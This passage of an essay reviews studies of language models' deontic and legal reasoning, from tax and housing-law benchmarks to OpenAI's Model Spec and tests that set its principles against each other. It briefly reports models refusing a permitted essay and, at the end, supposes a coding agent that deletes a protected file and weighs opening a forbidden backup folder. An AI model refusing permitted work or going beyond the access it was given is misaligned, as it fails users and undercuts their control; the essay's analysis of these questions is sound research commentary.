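In *DEONTICBENCH*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) tested both options on 6,232 tasks, each combining a legal text or policy, the facts of a case and a question. The model either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, which a solver runs. The table gives the best scores of eight general-purpose models on a small set of hard tasks from each area.

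| Area | Hard tasks | Best score | Model and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax: amount owed | 35 | 44.4% correct | o3, Prolog |
| Federal tax: does a claim follow? | 30 | 70.0 macro-F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct |
| Airline baggage fees | 80 | 90.8% correct | o3, Prolog with examples |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 macro-F1 | GPT-5.1, direct |
| State housing law | 78 | 46.8 macro-F1 | GPT-5.1, Prolog with examples |

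Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each possible answer and averages the results. Random guessing scores about 50 if "yes" and "no" are equally common, so the best housing result, 46.6 according to the paper's abstract, is no better than guessing. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 44.4% on tax is wide, from about 29% to 60%.

Dou and colleagues also examined the Prolog programs for hard tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was misencoding facts such as a person's filing status. In baggage fee calculations, most errors were arithmetic. A better deontic logic would correct few of these errors.

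The follow-up study, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, stored the legal text in a file instead of putting it in the prompt. The model could search the file with ordinary commands, read the relevant parts and run calculations. The results for tax amounts under one such setup, Terminus-KIRA, were:

| Model | Direct answer | With search and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% |
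| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that tools help frontier models and harm weaker open-source ones. But the largest Qwen, an open-source model, has the best score in the table, although it fell from 19% to 0% on baggage fees. Slowness may also explain some of the losses, since a quarter of the open-source models' attempts under this setup exceeded the ten-minute limit. The gains are only comparable within the study, since GPT-5.1 scored 54% here without tools but 16% when it answered directly in the original benchmark.

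There appear to be no published results for the newest models on these tasks. Models have improved quickly, so current ones would probably score higher.

### Tests of single inferences

When a model gets a question about a real statute wrong, it is hard to tell whether it reasoned badly or misread the text. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) uses short inferences instead. It compares inferences about obligation and permission with inferences of the same form about what is certain or possible. Each pattern is filled with content that agrees with common sense, content that contradicts it, and nonsense words. The test set has 640 normative problems and 480 about certainty, plus 480 two-premise arguments of each kind.

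Without examples, GPT-4o, the best of the five models, got 84% of the normative problems right and 94% of the problems about certainty. With one example of each pattern, it got 97% of the normative problems and 92% of the certainty problems right. On the two-premise arguments without examples, the score was higher for normative problems (78%) than for certainty problems (63%). The models therefore had no general weakness in reasoning about norms. Content mattered more, as GPT-4o's score on the normative problems fell from 94% to 72% when the problems contradicted common sense.

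Some of the supposed errors are disputable. Most models did badly on the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", which axiom D guarantees. But on one test item, GPT-4o answered that "You must take care of your health" does not imply "You can choose to take care of your health", because "can choose to" suggests that the act is optional. That answer seems reasonable to me. The models also tended to accept the step from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie". Ozeki and colleagues count this as a mistake, although it is an instance of Ross's paradox and a theorem of SDL, so a model's score depends partly on which logic is used to mark the test.

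*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify possible violations of a rule. It uses the Wason selection task, a classic experiment in psychology. The model is given the rule "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves" and four cards, "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves", and must choose which to turn over. The right answer is "blood" and "no gloves", since only these can reveal a breach. Fewer than 10% of people solve the original version, which has an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers.

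All nine models did better on the 80 problems with norms than on the 80 with descriptive rules. Without examples, Qwen3-14B solved 97.5% of the norm problems and 52.5% of the descriptive ones, while gpt-oss-120b solved 100% and 70%. Part of this advantage may come from familiar content rather than the word "must", because the descriptive rules paired their conditions arbitrarily.

The models' errors also reflected a tendency to choose cards that matched words in the rule and to overlook "not". This tendency can help with prohibitions, where the rule names the forbidden act, but hurt with obligations, where the violation is an omission. When the condition contained no "not", the smaller gpt-oss-20b chose the card showing a prohibited result 95% of the time, but the card showing that a required result was missing only 55% of the time.

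The word "must" can itself mislead. For Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, people and GPT-4o rated how strongly sentences expressed an obligation, from 0 to 5:

| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations, without words like "must" | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday situations, with such words | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| Situations involving duties, without such words | 3.11 | 0.30 |
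| Situations involving duties, with such words | 4.17 | 4.95 |

In a separate yes-or-no test, adding such words raised the share of everyday sentences that GPT-4o classified as deontic from 2% to 98%. The test is somewhat unfair, since "You must take an umbrella" does have the form of an obligation, and people's ratings rose too. The third row of the table is more worrying because it shows that GPT-4o missed most duties that people recognised without a keyword. A program that extracts norms from prose would miss them too. Park and colleagues report that examples combined with explicit reasoning reduce the bias.

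### From prose to formal rules

An experienced person can encode only four or five pages of law a day. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate part of an Australian telecommunications code on complaints into defeasible deontic logic. They compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. A version of GPT-4o further trained on other parts of the code produced 45 rules, of which 36 had the same meaning as an expert's rule, giving a precision of 80% and a recall of 69%. In all the experiments in this comparison, the models correctly labelled every conclusion as an obligation, permission or prohibition.

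Deciding what to include was harder. One clause allows a supplier to close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. A translation listed these permissions but left out the general rule that the supplier must not close a complaint, so it did not prohibit closing one when none of the permissions applied.

An encoding that differs from the experts' is not always wrong. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of copyright law. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. Agreement rose to only 26% to 53% after the coders settled on a common vocabulary. A legal provision, like the ban on the centre cell of the robot's grid, can have several reasonable formal readings.

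The instructions required each rule to have a single conclusion, so the experiment did not test chains of compensatory obligations. The instructions also did not require the models to say which rule takes priority in a conflict.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) comes closest to testing contrary-to-duty reasoning, using logics designed for it. It gave language models 103 short arguments, 47 of them typical of medical ethics. In one, a feverish and confused patient refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. Respect for autonomy would normally count against treating him, but his refusal is not autonomous, so the reason to treat prevails. The model translates the argument into a logic, a theorem prover checks it, and the model has up to three chances to repair a failed proof.

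Farjami and colleagues compared ordinary first-order logic, SDL, Åqvist's system E and Carmo and Jones's logic. GPT-4o with SDL did best, producing valid explanations for 78% of the arguments. This doesn't show that SDL is the better logic, because models made more syntax errors in the richer logics, and the dataset does not appear to focus on duties that arise after a breach, which those logics were built to express. The dataset's conflicts between reasons, like the one about the patient, are meant to have a resolution.

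None of these studies reports results for contrary-to-duty obligations or for conflicts that stay unresolved, and no other test of language models on contrary-to-duty reasoning seems to exist. A simple test could use the cottage rules. The model would be told that an inland owner has put up a white fence, then asked whether the owner has broken a rule and what colour the fence ought to be. A model that treats the rule about white fences as an exception would get the colour right but miss the violation.

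### OpenAI's Model Spec as a norm base

Companies also write norms in prose for the language models themselves. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. From the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), we can reconstruct a norm base with priorities:

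| Norm | Who sets it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safety boundaries | OpenAI | Firm |
| Directions for an application | Developer | Valid within OpenAI's boundaries |
| Directions for a piece of work | User | Valid within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer |
| Defaults, for instance on following social norms | OpenAI | Defeasible |

A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. It ranks norms mainly by authority, as in the example of Corporal O'Reilly's orders. If a developer has limited a shop's AI assistant to questions about deliveries and a user asks it for legal advice, the developer's instruction prevails.

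Authority alone cannot settle a conflict between two norms that both come from OpenAI. Honesty may favour telling a frightened patient the odds, while care favours waiting until the patient asks. Minimising harm involves a similar tension because it covers both firm boundaries and an action's foreseeable consequences, which are a matter of degree. The Spec therefore leaves some of the ranking of norms to the model's judgment, and a new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people want.

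Worked examples could show how to rank such norms, but only if the norms in them conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

### Requests that set two principles against each other

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked systematically for such cases in an earlier version of the Spec. They took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured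 either value. The answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

Three models then judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Spec. All five failed on 1.1% of randomly sampled requests, 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly with each other, and 9.7% of requests where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues infer that the Spec itself is often at fault. For example, answering a risky question that may come from a genuine researcher violates a safety principle, while refusing violates the instruction to assume good intentions.

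The rules in such cases are consistent by Marcus's definition, because everyone could obey them in a world where nobody asks such questions. "Logical inconsistencies" is therefore too strong a term for these cases. The Spec has a conflict with no clear priority, which can be repaired by adding one.

The failure of all five models is also weaker evidence of a dilemma than it looks. Five models with similar training may all make the same avoidable mistake, whereas in a dilemma every answer breaks some norm. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec required them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. By the study's own reading of the Spec, they could have given a compliant answer.

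The judges often disagreed too, with any two agreeing on about 70% of the answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one that contained no false statements. One judge found this compliant, but another thought that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy.

### After a model's mistake

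These requests test what a model chooses but not what it does after choosing wrongly. The five values, as Newsroom America summarises them, do not include a contrary-to-duty obligation. Honesty about its own actions implies that a model should not conceal a mistake, but this is a primary obligation. Care for the people affected could support a duty to repair the damage.

If a coding agent deletes a file that the user told it to keep, it ought to tell the user and, if it can, restore the file. But if the only backup is in a folder that the user told it not to open, the duty to restore the file conflicts with that instruction. The chain of command does not obviously help, because both instructions come from the user. The agent can report the deletion and ask for access. If the user is away and the system will soon erase the backup, the agent needs a norm about how far it may go to undo its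 own mistakes.
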